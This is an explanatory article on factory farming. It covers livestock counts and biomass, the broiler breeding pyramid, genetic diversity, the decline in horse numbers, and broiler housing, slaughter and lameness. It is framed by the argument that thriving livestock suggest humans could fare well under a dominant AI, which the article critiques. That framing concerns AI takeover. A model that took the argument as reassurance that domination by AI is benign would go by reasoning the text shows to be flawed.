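# Factory farming and the question of whether numerous livestock are thriving

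## How many farm animals there are, and the argument built on the numbers

Factory farming is the raising of animals for food in large numbers and at high density, usually indoors or in bare yards, with feed brought to them. The main land animals farmed this way are chickens, pigs and cattle. Farmers breed them for meat, eggs and milk, and decide which ones reproduce and when most of them die. In 2024 the world produced 374 million tonnes of meat, 985 million tonnes of milk and 100 million tonnes of eggs, according to *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025), published by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). Most world figures on livestock are based on data that governments report to FAO.

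Chickens, pigs and cattle are among the most numerous large animals on Earth. Some people take these numbers as a sign that a species can do well under the rule of a more powerful one, which gives them hope for a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) holds more power than humans do.

### Animals killed and animals alive

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), a yearly compilation of FAO data for animal advocates. The total rose by 1.85 per cent from 2023, about twice the growth rate of the human population. Chickens make up nearly nine in ten of these deaths, with 76.3 billion slaughtered in 2023 according to FAO. Ducks follow at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cattle together.

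Sentient Media's *How many animals are killed for food every day* uses FAO's 2022 data to give daily averages of 4 million pigs and 846,000 cattle, or about 1.5 billion pigs and 310 million cattle a year. The pig figure should still be close, because pig slaughter seems to have levelled off since 2023. The cattle figure is less certain. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023) used an FAO count of 332 million for 2021, and a 7 per cent drop in one year looks more like a revision of the data than a change in farming.

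Slaughter totals cover animals killed for meat, so they omit the male chicks that egg producers kill soon after hatching because those birds will never lay eggs. They also omit animals that die on the farm before reaching slaughter age.

FAO counts the animals alive in a country at one time separately from those slaughtered. It calls them the country's "stocks" and defines them as the animals present on the day of a survey. If a country holds several surveys in a year, FAO uses the one closest to the beginning of the year, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Number of poultry birds*. The World Economic Forum (2019) put the world's stocks at 19 billion chickens, 1.5 billion cattle and 1 billion pigs. The table compares these with Sentient Media's 2022 slaughter figures, converted from daily to annual totals.

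| Animal | Alive at one time | Slaughtered in a year | Slaughtered per year for each animal alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 19 billion | 75 billion | about 4 |
| Pigs | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | about 1.5 |
| Cattle | 1.5 billion | 0.31 billion | about 0.2 |

The last column varies so much because the animals live for such different lengths of time. In a population that neither grows nor shrinks, a simple relation holds:

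animals alive at one time = deaths per year × average lifespan in years

If 75 billion chickens die each year, about 205 million hatch on an average day. If each lives 42 days, a common slaughter age for broilers (chickens raised for meat), the birds alive on any given day are those that hatched in the past 42 days. That is 42 times 205 million, or about 8.6 billion.

A third quantity is the animal-year, which is one animal living for one year, or several animals in succession whose lives add up to a year. Farms that hold 8.6 billion broilers throughout a year account for 8.6 billion broiler-years, each made up of the lives of almost nine birds, one after another.

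Chickens outnumber cattle about 240 to 1 by deaths, but about 13 to 1 by animals alive, and therefore by animal-years, on the stock figures in the table. The latter ratio falls to 6 to 1 if one counts only the 8.6 billion broilers. Deaths matter most to someone who objects chiefly to killing, but estimating how much suffering or enjoyment farms contain requires animal-years, since a bad year holds more suffering than a bad month of the same intensity. Biologists usually use "population size" to mean the number alive.

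The relation also provides a check on published counts, and for chickens, two estimates from the same FAO database disagree. Multiplying FAO's 2023 slaughter figure by a typical lifespan, with an allowance for birds that die early, gives about 10 billion broilers alive at one time. Subtracting laying hens from FAO's chicken stocks gives nearly 19 billion.

Part of the gap may come from how farmers fill in survey forms. Broiler barns stand empty for about two weeks between flocks, and a farmer whose barn is empty on survey day may report the number it usually holds. Some countries also report a single figure for all poultry, which then appears under chickens. As late as 2019, FAO's tables listed 275 million chickens in Bangladesh and 301 million laying hens, although the first number should include the second. FAO states that it cannot assess the overall accuracy of the data its member countries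 collect. The number of broilers alive is therefore uncertain by a factor of almost two, but chickens are by far the most numerous farm animal even on the lower figure.

### Livestock by weight

Counting individuals favours small animals. Rodents and bats make up over 90 per cent of individual mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025). Ecologists therefore often compare species by biomass, the combined weight of all their members, which better indicates how much food and land each species uses.

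*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals together weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals. The combined weight of humans and domesticated mammals has since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while that of wild mammals has fallen to about 60 million. The 60 million figure comes from the institute's press release, *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025); the paper's abstract gives the fall only as "more than 2-fold".

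Most of the decline in the total weight of wild mammals was at sea, where marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes to about 40 million, mainly because of industrial whaling in the mid-twentieth century. Over the same 170 years, the total weight of humans rose by roughly 700 per cent and that of domesticated mammals by 400 per cent.

Cattle make up 38 per cent of the weight of all mammals today, slightly more than humans at 36 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Pigs make up 3 per cent, about as much as all sea mammals combined. All wild mammals, on land and at sea, make up 5 per cent. The wild boar, the ancestor of the domestic pig, numbers about 20 million and ranks second by total weight among wild land mammals, but domestic pigs outnumber it by about fifty to one.

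Poultry also outweigh wild birds, though the comparison is less certain. Poultry weigh about 30 million tonnes in total. Estimates for wild birds are 5 million or 24 million tonnes, depending on the method, and the usual figure of 11 million is the geometric mean of the two. At the higher estimate, poultry are only modestly heavier.

The livestock estimate is more solid than the wild mammal estimate, which needs far more guesswork. The livestock estimate multiplies FAO's head counts by an average weight for each species and region. For wild mammals, Greenspoon's group had population reports for 392 species, about 6 per cent of those in the analysis, and used a statistical model to fill in the rest. The reported species are mostly the well-studied ones and account for over half of the total weight, which limits the error. Luca Santini and colleagues have nonetheless argued that such reports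 are unfit for estimating global biomass. Greenspoon's group replied that they remain the best data there are. The dispute could move wild mammals' share of 5 per cent by a few percentage points, but the share would still be small.

Livestock have added more weight to the world's land mammals than the loss of wild animals took away. Land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total 100,000 years ago, nearly all of it wild, and about 250 million tonnes by 1850. The fourfold rise since then depended on energy unavailable to wild animals. People burn fossil fuels, make synthetic fertiliser, clear land and grow high-yielding crops, and they feed much of the harvest to farm animals. Farm animal numbers also closely follow human decisions and setbacks. When African swine fever spread through Asia in 2018 and 2019 and farmers culled their herds, the number of pigs slaughtered worldwide dropped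 sharply for two years, then began to climb again in 2022.

### How many live on factory farms

There is no agreed definition of a factory farm. The nearest equivalent in US regulation is the concentrated animal feeding operation, or CAFO. An animal feeding operation is a farm that confines animals for at least 45 days in a 12-month period. Whether it counts as concentrated depends on how many animals it holds, with thresholds that vary by species, and on how it handles its waste water. According to Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023), a medium-sized CAFO has 300 to 999 cattle, or 37,500 to 124,999 chickens.

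The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, uses this definition to calculate the share of US livestock that is factory-farmed. It applies the Environmental Protection Agency's CAFO thresholds to the US Census of Agriculture, which records how many animals farms of each size hold, and counts animals on farms above the thresholds as factory-farmed. For 2022 the result is 99 per cent of US livestock, or just over 10 billion animals. That is evidently a total for the year, not the number alive on one day, because the country had only about 2 billion chickens alive at a time in 2017.

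The share is above 99 per cent for chickens raised for meat and for turkeys, above 98 per cent for laying hens and pigs, and 75 per cent for cattle. Many of the cattle counted spend months on pasture, but are included because they later spend at least 45 days in a feedlot, where farmers fatten them on grain before slaughter. So 75 per cent is the share of cattle that pass through intensive confinement, and the share of their total time that cattle spend there is lower.

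A more basic limitation is that the thresholds count animals and ignore floor space. Five hundred cows in a barn of 500 square metres are classified the same way as 500 cows in a barn of 2,000. Our World in Data judges that few of the largest farms give their animals generous room, which is plausible given the cost of space, but the census does not measure floor space.

The Sentience Institute estimates that 74 per cent of farmed land animals worldwide live on factory farms, about 23 billion at any given time. This figure is much less certain than the American one, because most countries publish nothing like the US farm census and the global estimate borrows assumptions from the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group that did not clearly document how it reached them. The only available check is a comparison with the United States, where the share is 99 per cent. The global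 estimate is lower, as expected, since American farming is unusually intensive and relies heavily on chickens. This comparison supports the claim that most farmed land animals live in intensive confinement, but it is too rough to distinguish 74 per cent from 60 or 85.

Adding farmed fish raises the estimated share of farmed animals in factory farms to 94 per cent. The Sentience Institute's central estimate is 111 billion farmed fish, within a range of 39 to 216 billion, and the Institute assumes that nearly all fish farming is intensive. Fish deserve study in their own right, but they add little to an argument that people usually make about chickens, pigs and cattle.

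### How anyone can tell how an animal is doing

The share of animals on factory farms describes their housing, not their welfare. Welfare is how an animal's life goes for the animal, including its health, its feelings and what it is able to do. Animals can't tell us this in words, so researchers combine several kinds of evidence, each with its own limitations.

Health records are the most plentiful evidence of farm animals' welfare. They show how many animals die before slaughter, go lame, or have wounds or infections. Researchers call a sign an animal-based measure when they assess it by observing the animal, for instance by scoring how it walks, instead of inferring it from the size of its pen. Health records can miss fear or boredom in an animal that is physically sound.

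Behaviour fills some of that gap. When an animal repeats one pointless movement for hours, or keeps trying to do something its pen prevents, there is reason to suspect that the pen denies it something it needs.

Preference tests make an animal choose between options, and often make it work for its choice. An experimenter can put a nest behind a weighted door, add weight until the hen stops pushing, and compare the result with the weight she will push to reach food. The harder she works, the more the nest matters to her. The method ranks the options on offer but cannot show whether the best of them is good, and animals, like people, sometimes choose what later harms them.

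Judgement-bias tests try to measure mood. The experimenter teaches an animal that one sound means food and another means something unpleasant, then plays a sound halfway between the two. Anxious or depressed people tend to expect the worst from ambiguous events, so if animals from a barren pen avoid the halfway sound more often than animals from a richer one, researchers take this as a sign of lower mood. Researchers have to infer the feeling from the response, and results differ between experiments, so these tests are most convincing when the animals' health and behaviour support the same conclusion.

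### The argument from numbers

People seldom state the hopeful reading of livestock numbers as a formal argument, but it can be written as two premises and two conclusions. In premise 1, a "dominant agent" is a species or system with the power to decide how others live, breed and die.

1. Chickens, pigs and cattle are numerous because a dominant agent, humanity, keeps them.
2. Numerous species are doing well.
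3. So being dominated is compatible with doing well.
4. So humans might do well under a dominant AI.

Premise 1 is well supported. Farmers control breeding, grow the feed and decide the size of the herd, and pig numbers fall and recover with those decisions. But according to the biomass figures, wild mammals lost more than half of their total weight over the same 170 years, also under human domination. Domination coincided with growth for the species that people wanted to eat or milk, so cattle are a biased sample for judging how dominated species fare in general.

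The argument depends on premise 2, which everyday language makes easy to accept. Writers on wildlife use words such as "flourish" for species whose numbers rise. Our World in Data, for example, attributes the growth of deer populations in Europe and North America to the loss of wolves and lynxes, and adds that "with few predators, prey can flourish." This causes no confusion in ecology, because everyone understands that the word refers to abundance. The same article mentions that several countries cull deer as pests.

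The problem arises when "doing well" is applied to humans instead of deer. If it means only being numerous, premise 2 is true by definition, but the conclusion is only that there might be a great many humans under a dominant AI, which few people would find reassuring by itself. If it means having the kind of life a human would hope for, the conclusion is interesting, but premise 2 becomes a factual claim about how chickens, pigs and cattle live, which their numbers cannot establish. The argument is persuasive only if the reader takes the phrase in the first sense in premise 2 and in the second sense in the conclusion.

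Premise 2 therefore needs a separate test for each meaning of "doing well." The meaning closest to the numbers is biological success, which is leaving descendants for an individual and persisting and spreading for a population. Population size is relevant to biological success, but whether it is enough depends on what biologists mean by fitness (roughly, an organism's contribution of offspring to later generations) and on whether it is the individual or the population that succeeds.

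On the welfare reading, premise 2 depends on the evidence about broilers, pigs and cattle. Each has to be considered separately because their housing, ailments and ages at slaughter differ so much. The evidence also has to include the economics of farming, since conditions that result from costs are unlikely to change merely because people disapprove of them.

A life worth living contains more good than bad for the one who lives it. This is a lower standard than good welfare, since an animal could suffer a good deal and still meet it. If "thriving" means having a life worth living, the number of animals could matter in itself. On some ethical theories, a larger number is a better outcome if most farm animals meet this standard. If most don't, each additional billion is a loss on the same theories, and the growth since 1850 becomes evidence against the hopeful reading.

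Thriving requires more than any of these. An animal thrives if it does well over its whole life as the kind of creature it is. How much that requires is disputed, but possible requirements include living to something like a natural age, being able to do what its species is disposed to do, and having some control over its life. An animal could have a life worth living without fully meeting any of them.

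The move from step 3 to step 4 would be a problem even if livestock passed all of these tests. One dominated species doing well would be enough to show that being dominated is compatible with doing well, but it wouldn't show how likely that outcome is for any other species. People keep cattle because they want beef and milk. The precedent would bear on humanity's chances only if a dominant AI had a comparable reason to keep humans, and if that reason led it to treat them in ways they could accept.

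## What population size says about biological success

Biological success can mean at least four things, and a population can do well by one measure and badly by another. The view that livestock are thriving because they are numerous is based on only one of these measures, the number of animals alive.

### Four meanings of success

An individual's reproductive fitness depends on whether its offspring go on to breed. A hen that hatches a hundred chicks, none of which breeds, eventually has no more living descendants than a hen that hatches none.

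A gene's success is the number of copies of it that exist, or the share of the population that carries it. This can differ from an individual's fitness because relatives share genes. A worker honeybee rarely has young of her own, but she feeds a queen who carries many of the same genes, and those genes spread through the queen's offspring.

A population can be large even if its animals have no fitness. American farms had 5.4 million mules in 1920, nearly all of them sterile because a mule is a cross between a horse and a donkey. Farmers maintained the population by continuing to breed horses with donkeys.

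Persistence is the chance that a population will still exist after some period, such as a century. Large populations are more likely to persist, since a bad winter can wipe out a small population but not a large one. But size offers little protection against a threat that reaches every member at once. The passenger pigeon probably numbered in the billions in nineteenth-century North America. Hunters killed the birds in enormous numbers while settlers cleared their forests, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914.

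### Domestication as a bargain

In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), the American writer Stephen Budiansky argued that farm animals benefited from domestication. He argued that some species scavenged around human settlements, found food and protection there, and gradually lost the defences that had kept them alive in the wild, rather than being forced into service by people. The philosopher Clare Palmer (1997) quotes his claim that "animals chose us as much as we chose them" in *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract*.

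Saying that animals "chose" domestication is a figure of speech for natural selection, in which animals that tolerated people left more young than animals that fled. People also preferred animals that stayed as friendly and dependent in adulthood as they were when young. According to *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*, a review of Budiansky's book in First Things, he held that even cattle raised for slaughter benefit because their kind survives. He also claimed that horses would be extinct by now without domestication.

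In *An Animal's Place*, a 2002 article for the New York Times, the journalist Michael Pollan called domestication "an evolutionary, rather than a political, development," in which a few opportunistic species did better in alliance with humans than on their own. As evidence, he compared 10,000 wolves in North America with 50 million dogs.

The fact that dogs outnumber wolves is weaker evidence of dogs' success than it seems. According to College of Charleston teaching notes on Pollan's article, dogs outnumber wolves partly because people destroyed the wolves. Killing wolves raises the ratio of dogs to wolves even if no dog is better off. To show that dogs gained, one would have to compare them with their ancestors before humans became a threat, or with wolves that people left alone.

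Palmer also raises doubts about the history. Other accounts of domestication begin with a changing climate, the protection of crops, the supply of special foods for feasts, or a human liking for pets, and she thinks the evidence will probably never settle which is right. In a 1992 review of Budiansky's book, the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge accused him of confusing natural selection with artificial selection, in which people choose which animals breed. Artificial selection produces today's farm animals, however domestication began.

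Palmer mainly criticises the idea that the relationship between people and farm animals resembles a contract. In Thomas Hobbes's political theory, people give up some freedom to a ruler in return for protection, and may disobey if the ruler threatens their lives or can no longer protect them. Farm animals cannot understand or accept such terms. Most of them also cannot leave, because breeding has changed their bodies and behaviour so much that they could not survive in the wild, and Palmer argues that consent is meaningless without an alternative.

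She also doubts that a species can be better or worse off at all. She asks whether we would think humanity was better off if alien invaders bred huge numbers of people for their fat, their docility and the size of their babies. The example separates population size from benefit because the population grows while people lose everything else they value.

Budiansky replies that individual animals gain real safety from predators, starvation and parasites, and domestic animals do escape many of the dangers that kill wild ones. But he accepts that humans break the contract if they leave domesticated animals with worse shelter or protection than the animals would have had in the wild. Pollan calls the bargain a great success "at least until our own time." His example of a good farm, a Virginia farm that moves its hens across open pasture, is one he describes as "typical of nothing." So neither writer's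 argument defends factory farming.

### Harari's reply

In *Industrial Farming Is One of the Worst Crimes in History*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2015) accepts that large populations are a kind of success. Ten thousand years ago the chicken was a rare bird confined to small parts of South Asia, and it is now probably the most widespread bird ever. He calls domesticated species "collectively the most successful animals in the world" but "individually the most miserable animals that have ever existed."

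Harari argues that farm animals can keep reproducing even when some of their needs are unmet. Evolution shaped their drives because those drives helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but a drive doesn't vanish when it stops being useful. Wild calves had to bond with their mothers to survive and had to play to learn social skills. A farmer can now take a calf from her mother, feed and vaccinate the calf, and later inseminate her artificially. She will survive and have calves of her own, but she still wants her mother and other calves to play with.

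A large population is weaker evidence of welfare on a farm than in the wild. A wild animal that breeds has at least found food, avoided serious illness and attracted a mate, which is some evidence that it has lived tolerably well. On a farm, people supply what reproduction requires and can neglect the animal's other needs. Farmers do have a reason to avoid neglect that cuts output, and Harari grants, for example, that a cow gives less milk if she goes unfed, but this protects only the needs that affect output.

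Thousands of years of breeding may have weakened some of the old drives, which leaves a gap in the argument. Farmers have long preferred docile animals, and a need that has faded no longer causes suffering when it goes unmet. Behavioural research would have to establish which needs remain. The argument also doesn't establish that these are the most miserable animals ever to exist, because it explains how an animal could suffer and still breed, but not how much it suffers.

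Harari argues that a wild rhinoceros from a species close to extinction is probably more satisfied than a calf fattened in a small box, and no less content for being one of the last. The calf gains nothing from belonging to a numerous species. This seems right for animals that cannot know how many of them there are. But Harari concedes more than he needs to in calling farm animals an evolutionary success, because that success is uneven.

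### The breeding pyramid

Most farm animals have no offspring. Broilers go to slaughter at about six weeks, but hens don't start to lay until around five or six months. Modern laying hens reach maturity and lay roughly 300 eggs a year, but egg farms keep no cocks with them, so the eggs are infertile. Pigs raised for meat usually go to slaughter at about six months, around puberty.

A small breeding stock produces all other broiler chickens. Broiler companies organise this stock in tiers, each much larger than the one above, and call the arrangement a pyramid.

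1. At the top are pedigree flocks, which the company keeps as separate lines. It selects some lines mainly for growth and meat, and others for laying enough eggs as well. Staff weigh and examine the young birds of each generation and breed from a small fraction of them.
2. Great-grandparent flocks multiply each line without mixing it with the others.
3. Grandparent flocks cross the lines in pairs. One cross supplies the mothers of broilers and another supplies the fathers. The company needs only one sex from each cross, so the rest of the chicks have no part in further breeding.
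4. The parents, called broiler breeders, mate on breeding farms, where farmers restrict their feed and leave them hungry so that they don't grow too heavy to breed.
5. Hatcheries incubate the parents' eggs for three weeks and send the day-old chicks to broiler barns.

A parent hen produces about 140 chicks in a laying period of roughly forty weeks. Suppose that each hen in the two tiers above her produces 50 daughters that go on to breed, a round number chosen for illustration that allows for infertile eggs, early deaths and males not needed for breeding. The table traces the female line of the breeding pyramid down to the 75 billion chickens that people slaughter each year, treating them all as broilers.

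| Tier | Broilers descended from each hen | Hens needed for 75 billion broilers |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 140 | about 540 million |
| Grandparents | 140 × 50 = 7,000 | about 11 million |
| Great-grandparents | 7,000 × 50 = 350,000 | about 210,000 |

The true numbers will differ, partly because the 75 billion includes old laying hens and village chickens. Still, only about one bird in a hundred becomes a parent, and around two hundred thousand hens near the top of the breeding hierarchy could be the ancestors of almost the whole world supply. A pedigree hen, one tier higher, could have millions of broiler descendants.

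Breeding companies don't return broilers, or their parents or grandparents, to the pedigree flocks. A parent hen has 140 chicks, far more than a wild hen could raise, but no grandchildren, because all her chicks go to slaughter. After several generations, only birds from the pedigree flocks still have living descendants.

A broiler has no chance of breeding, because its place in the breeding pyramid rules that out before it hatches. Most wild birds also die without breeding, but each chick has some chance of doing so. In any population of steady size, the average female leaves only one daughter who breeds, and a wild female chick could be that daughter.

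Pig companies use a similar pyramid. A sow may wean 50 or 60 piglets before the farmer kills or sells her because her output has fallen, and artificial insemination lets one boar father thousands of piglets a year. Cattle do better by this measure, since most beef and dairy cows calve at least once, though few bulls ever breed.

### Gene copies and genetic diversity

Farm animals do better if success is measured by the number of copies of their DNA. In a passage from *Sapiens* reprinted in Stone Pier Press' *How animals lost out to humans*, Harari says that farming was "a wonderful boon" for chickens, cattle, pigs and sheep by that measure. A broiler, like a worker honeybee, leaves no young but helps relatives that carry the same genes, because the sale of its meat pays for their upkeep. Genes for fast growth have spread this way into billions of birds.

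The gain in numbers went to the variants that breeders favoured, and many others disappeared. Three companies supply 90 per cent of the world's broiler chicks, according to Faunalytics' *From Wild Jungle Fowl To Monstrous Broiler Chickens*, a summary of research on chicken remains from several periods. Selective breeding has cut the genetic diversity of broilers by half or more compared with ancestral breeds.

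Adding more broilers doesn't restore that diversity, as a standard formula in genetics shows. The effective population size is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose diversity at the same rate as the real one. If M males and F females breed, it is roughly:

effective size = 4 × M × F ÷ (M + F)

A pedigree line with 50 cocks and 500 hens has an effective size of 4 × 50 × 500 ÷ 550, or about 182. The line would lose about 1 part in 364 of its remaining genetic diversity each generation, since the rate of loss is one divided by twice the effective size. If ten billion broilers descended from those birds, the effective size would still be 182, because the broilers don't breed. Selection lowers the effective size below 182 when many of the chosen birds come from the same families.

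Low genetic diversity makes a population less able to adapt to a new disease. Breeding companies reduce this risk by avoiding matings between close relatives and by keeping duplicate flocks in different countries. Modern broilers would also be unlikely to last long without people to manage their feeding and breeding. In one earlier study that Faunalytics cites, raising the slaughter age from five weeks to nine made the mortality rate seven times as high, because the birds' leg and breast muscle had outgrown their heart and lungs.

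### What became of the wild ancestors

Domestic cattle descend from the aurochs, a wild ox whose bulls stood up to 1.8 metres at the shoulder. It once ranged from western Europe and North Africa to India. The Indian form disappeared first, and its youngest known remains are about 3,800 years old. The last recorded aurochs, a female, died in the Jaktorów Forest in Poland in 1627.

The aurochs provides some of the best support for the bargain argument, because its only surviving lineages are those that became cattle. But this support is limited, because the danger that domestication saved them from came largely from people. People hunted the aurochs and turned much of its range into fields and pasture, some of it for cattle.

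The red junglefowl, the main wild ancestor of the chicken, still lives in the forests of South and Southeast Asia, but many now have domestic ancestry. *Historic samples reveal loss of wild genotype through domestic chicken introgression* compared the genomes of 51 chickens and 63 junglefowl, and checked them against junglefowl from about a century ago. Domestic ancestry in modern wild populations was around 20 to 50 per cent and varied between and within populations.

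A smaller study of junglefowl in Singapore, where the birds have returned to parts of their former range, supports this picture. *Historic and modern genomes unveil a domestic introgression gradient* describes a continuum from nearly wild birds to feral ones. It compares these birds with museum specimens collected in neighbouring Peninsular Malaysia 110 to 150 years earlier. The researchers also found physical traits that conservation staff can use to identify birds with little domestic ancestry.

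Interbreeding between chickens and wild junglefowl increases the number of domestic genes and reduces the wild population as a distinct form. This also matters for chickens, because most of the species' genetic diversity is in the much smaller junglefowl population, and the billions of chickens carry only a small selection of its genes.

### The fall in American horse numbers

Livestock numbers depend on people having a use for the animals, and they can fall when that use goes away, as happened with horses. In the early twentieth century, horses and mules pulled ploughs, wagons and harvesting machines on American farms, and the US Census of Agriculture recorded how many each farm kept.

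| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 0.25 |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 0.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| 1959 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The number of horses and mules fell by 88 per cent between 1920 and 1959. It dropped by about a quarter in the 1920s and again in the 1930s, by 45 per cent in the 1940s and by 60 per cent in the next nine years. The human population and farm output both grew over the period, so the country was no less able to feed horses. Tractors and trucks replaced the animals, and farmers could use the land that had grown horse feed for other crops.

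Much of a decline like this can happen through fewer births, though farmers also sold many unwanted horses for slaughter, some of them for pet food. If horses live for 20 years and a herd has an even spread of ages, stopping all breeding would halve the herd in ten years and end it in twenty. Populations of shorter-lived animals could shrink much faster. Broiler barns would be empty about six weeks after the last chicks hatched, and the last fattening pigs would be gone about six months after the last litter.

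Horses did not die out, however. Most of the population disappeared when horses were no longer needed for work, but people still kept them for riding, racing and company. The American Horse Council, an industry body, put the national total at 9.2 million in 2005 and about 6.6 million in 2023. Those totals include horses kept off farms, so they aren't directly comparable with the census figures, but they do suggest that these other uses brought back some of the lost population.

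Budiansky's claim that horses would have died out without domestication is plausible, given what happened to their closest wild relative. Przewalski's horse, from the steppes of Central Asia, disappeared from the wild in the 1960s and survived because zoos had bred a few captives, whose descendants conservationists later released. Domestic horses had many more owners to keep them alive. But Palmer's point about the lack of an exit applies to them too, since most working horses could not go back to living wild when farmers no longer wanted them.

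Chickens and pigs have fewer uses besides meat and eggs. If people stopped buying these, hobby farmers would probably keep both species alive, as they do with old breeds now, but in numbers much closer to millions than billions.

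## Chickens raised for meat

Broilers are by far the most numerous land animals on farms, so whether livestock are doing well depends more on them than on any other group. They live in much the same way in most countries because a few breeding companies supply the chicks and farmers use similar barns and feed.

### From hatchery to slaughter

Broiler chicks hatch in incubators among thousands of other eggs, without a hen. The eggs hatch at different times, so the first chicks wait for the last. Staff then sort, vaccinate and box the chicks, and a lorry takes them to a farm. Leftover yolk inside a chick's body feeds it at first. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, published *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a scientific opinion by Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues. EFSA says in *PLS*, its plain-language summary of the opinion, that chicks left without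 feed for more than 48 hours suffer prolonged hunger.

The farm is usually a closed barn holding tens of thousands of birds of the same age. Lines of feeders and drinkers run the length of the building. The birds live loose on litter, a layer of wood shavings, peat or similar material, and most never go outside.

Farmers measure crowding by stocking density, the weight of live birds on each square metre of floor. A new chick weighs about 40 grams and has plenty of room, but by slaughter it weighs about sixty times as much on the same floor. Danish farmers may keep 33 kilograms of birds per square metre, or up to 42 if they meet extra conditions such as low mortality in earlier flocks (AL-Saeedi, Thøfner and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*). At 42 kilograms, about 17 birds of 2.5 kilograms share each square metre, and each has slightly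 less floor than a sheet of A4 paper would cover. Some farmers send part of the flock to slaughter early, a practice called thinning, so that the remaining birds have room to grow heavier.

Farmers also control the light. Broilers eat little or nothing in the dark, so long hours of light make them grow faster. European Union rules require at least six hours of darkness in every 24, once the chicks have settled in. Nielsen and colleagues think barns should have at least 20 lux of light, about as much as a dimly lit room, with darker areas where birds can rest.

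The litter collects the droppings of the whole flock. Bacteria break these down and release ammonia, which irritates the eyes and airways. Chickens can scratch, forage and bathe in dust when the litter is dry and loose, but they can do little of this when it becomes wet and caked.

Shortly before slaughter, the farmer takes the feed away so that the birds' guts are emptier. A catching crew usually arrives at night, when the birds are calmer. Workers pick up several birds at a time by the legs and load them into crates, though some farms use a machine that sweeps the birds onto a conveyor belt. Rough handling can bruise birds, break their wings or dislocate their hips. On the lorry, birds in the middle of the stacked crates can overheat, and those on the outside can get cold. European rules allow hauliers to carry poultry without feed or water on journeys of less than 12 hours.

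At many slaughterhouses, workers hang the birds upside down by their legs from metal shackles. A conveyor pulls the birds' heads through electrified water, which should make them unconscious before a blade cuts their necks. A bird that lifts its head can miss the water, and one that receives too weak a current can still be conscious when its neck is cut. Other plants stun the birds with carbon dioxide, usually in rising concentrations, while they are still in their crates. This avoids shackling conscious birds, though the gas can be unpleasant to breathe. In *The Better Chicken Commitment*, the Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group that estimates how long animals spend in pain, expects that replacing water baths with a well-run gas system would substantially cut the time birds spend in intense pain.

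### Age at slaughter and natural lifespan

The average broiler in the European Union is 42 days old and weighs 2.5 kilograms at slaughter, according to the Welfare Footprint Institute. The American average is 47 days and 2.9 kilograms. Nielsen and colleagues give a range of 28 to 42 days for most European birds, which suggests that 42 is high for an average. In AL-Saeedi and colleagues' study, Danish flocks of Ross 308, one of the most common fast-growing strains, went to slaughter at about 34 days.

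Part of the variation comes from what customers buy. Processors need smaller birds to sell whole than to cut into breast fillets, and farmers can raise both from the same strain by sending them to slaughter at different ages.

A chicken of an ordinary backyard breed can live for five to ten years, so a broiler killed at 42 days has lived about 1 or 2 per cent of that time. It is the size of an adult bird but still cheeps like a chick.

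Unlike a backyard hen, a modern broiler that eats as much as it wants would probably not live for five years, because broilers' death rate rises steeply after the normal slaughter age. Its parents live for more than a year because farmers ration their feed. The broiler's short life therefore results from both its genes and the farmer's choice of slaughter date.

### Breeding for growth

In a study published in 2014, a University of Alberta team led by the poultry scientist Martin Zuidhof measured how much breeding has changed meat chickens. The university keeps old strains without selecting them for growth. The researchers raised 180 chicks from a 1957 strain, 180 from a 1978 strain and 180 Ross 308 chicks of the type sold in 2005, all on the same modern diet and in the same kind of pen.

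At 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams. Because the feed and housing were the same, these differences must come almost entirely from genes. Over the first 42 days, the 2005 birds used 1.7 grams of feed for each gram they gained, compared with 2.9 grams for the 1957 birds, though the 1957 birds spilled a good deal of their feed, which exaggerates the gap.

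Breast muscle has also grown as a share of body weight, from about 9 per cent at five weeks of age in a 1950s strain to nearly 18 per cent in a modern one, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*.

The table shows how much growth rates now differ between strains. Nicol, Abeyesinghe and Chang (2024) collected the figures in *An analysis of the welfare of fast-growing and slower-growing strains of broiler*, many of them from breeding companies' own guides.

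| Strain | Average gain per day | Weight and age |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb 500, fast-growing | 71 g | 2.5 kg at 35 days |
| Ross 308, fast-growing | 64 g | 2.3 kg at 35 days |
| Hubbard JA787, slower-growing | 51 g | 2.9 kg at 56 days |
| Ranger Gold, slower-growing | 46 g | 2.6 kg at 56 days |
| Light Sussex, a traditional breed | 18 g | 1.6 kg at 91 days |
| Junglefowl, the wild ancestor | 4 g | 0.36 kg at 84 days |

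"Slower-growing" is a relative term. A Ranger Gold gains more than ten times as much weight a day as a junglefowl, and a Light Sussex grows slowly compared with either commercial group. Breeders may not be able to make chickens grow much faster. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a bird growing at its apparent biological limit would reach 2.2 kilograms only 1.2 days sooner than current birds.

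### Lameness

A broiler's muscle grows faster than its skeleton. Leg bones lengthen as cartilage near their ends grows and then hardens into bone. In a fast-growing bird, the hardening can fall behind and leave a plug of soft cartilage near the top of the shin bone, a disorder called tibial dyschondroplasia. Heavy loads can also open small cracks near the ends of the bones, and bacteria from the blood may settle in them and destroy the tissue. The large breast shifts the bird's weight forward, so it changes its stance and stride to keep its balance.

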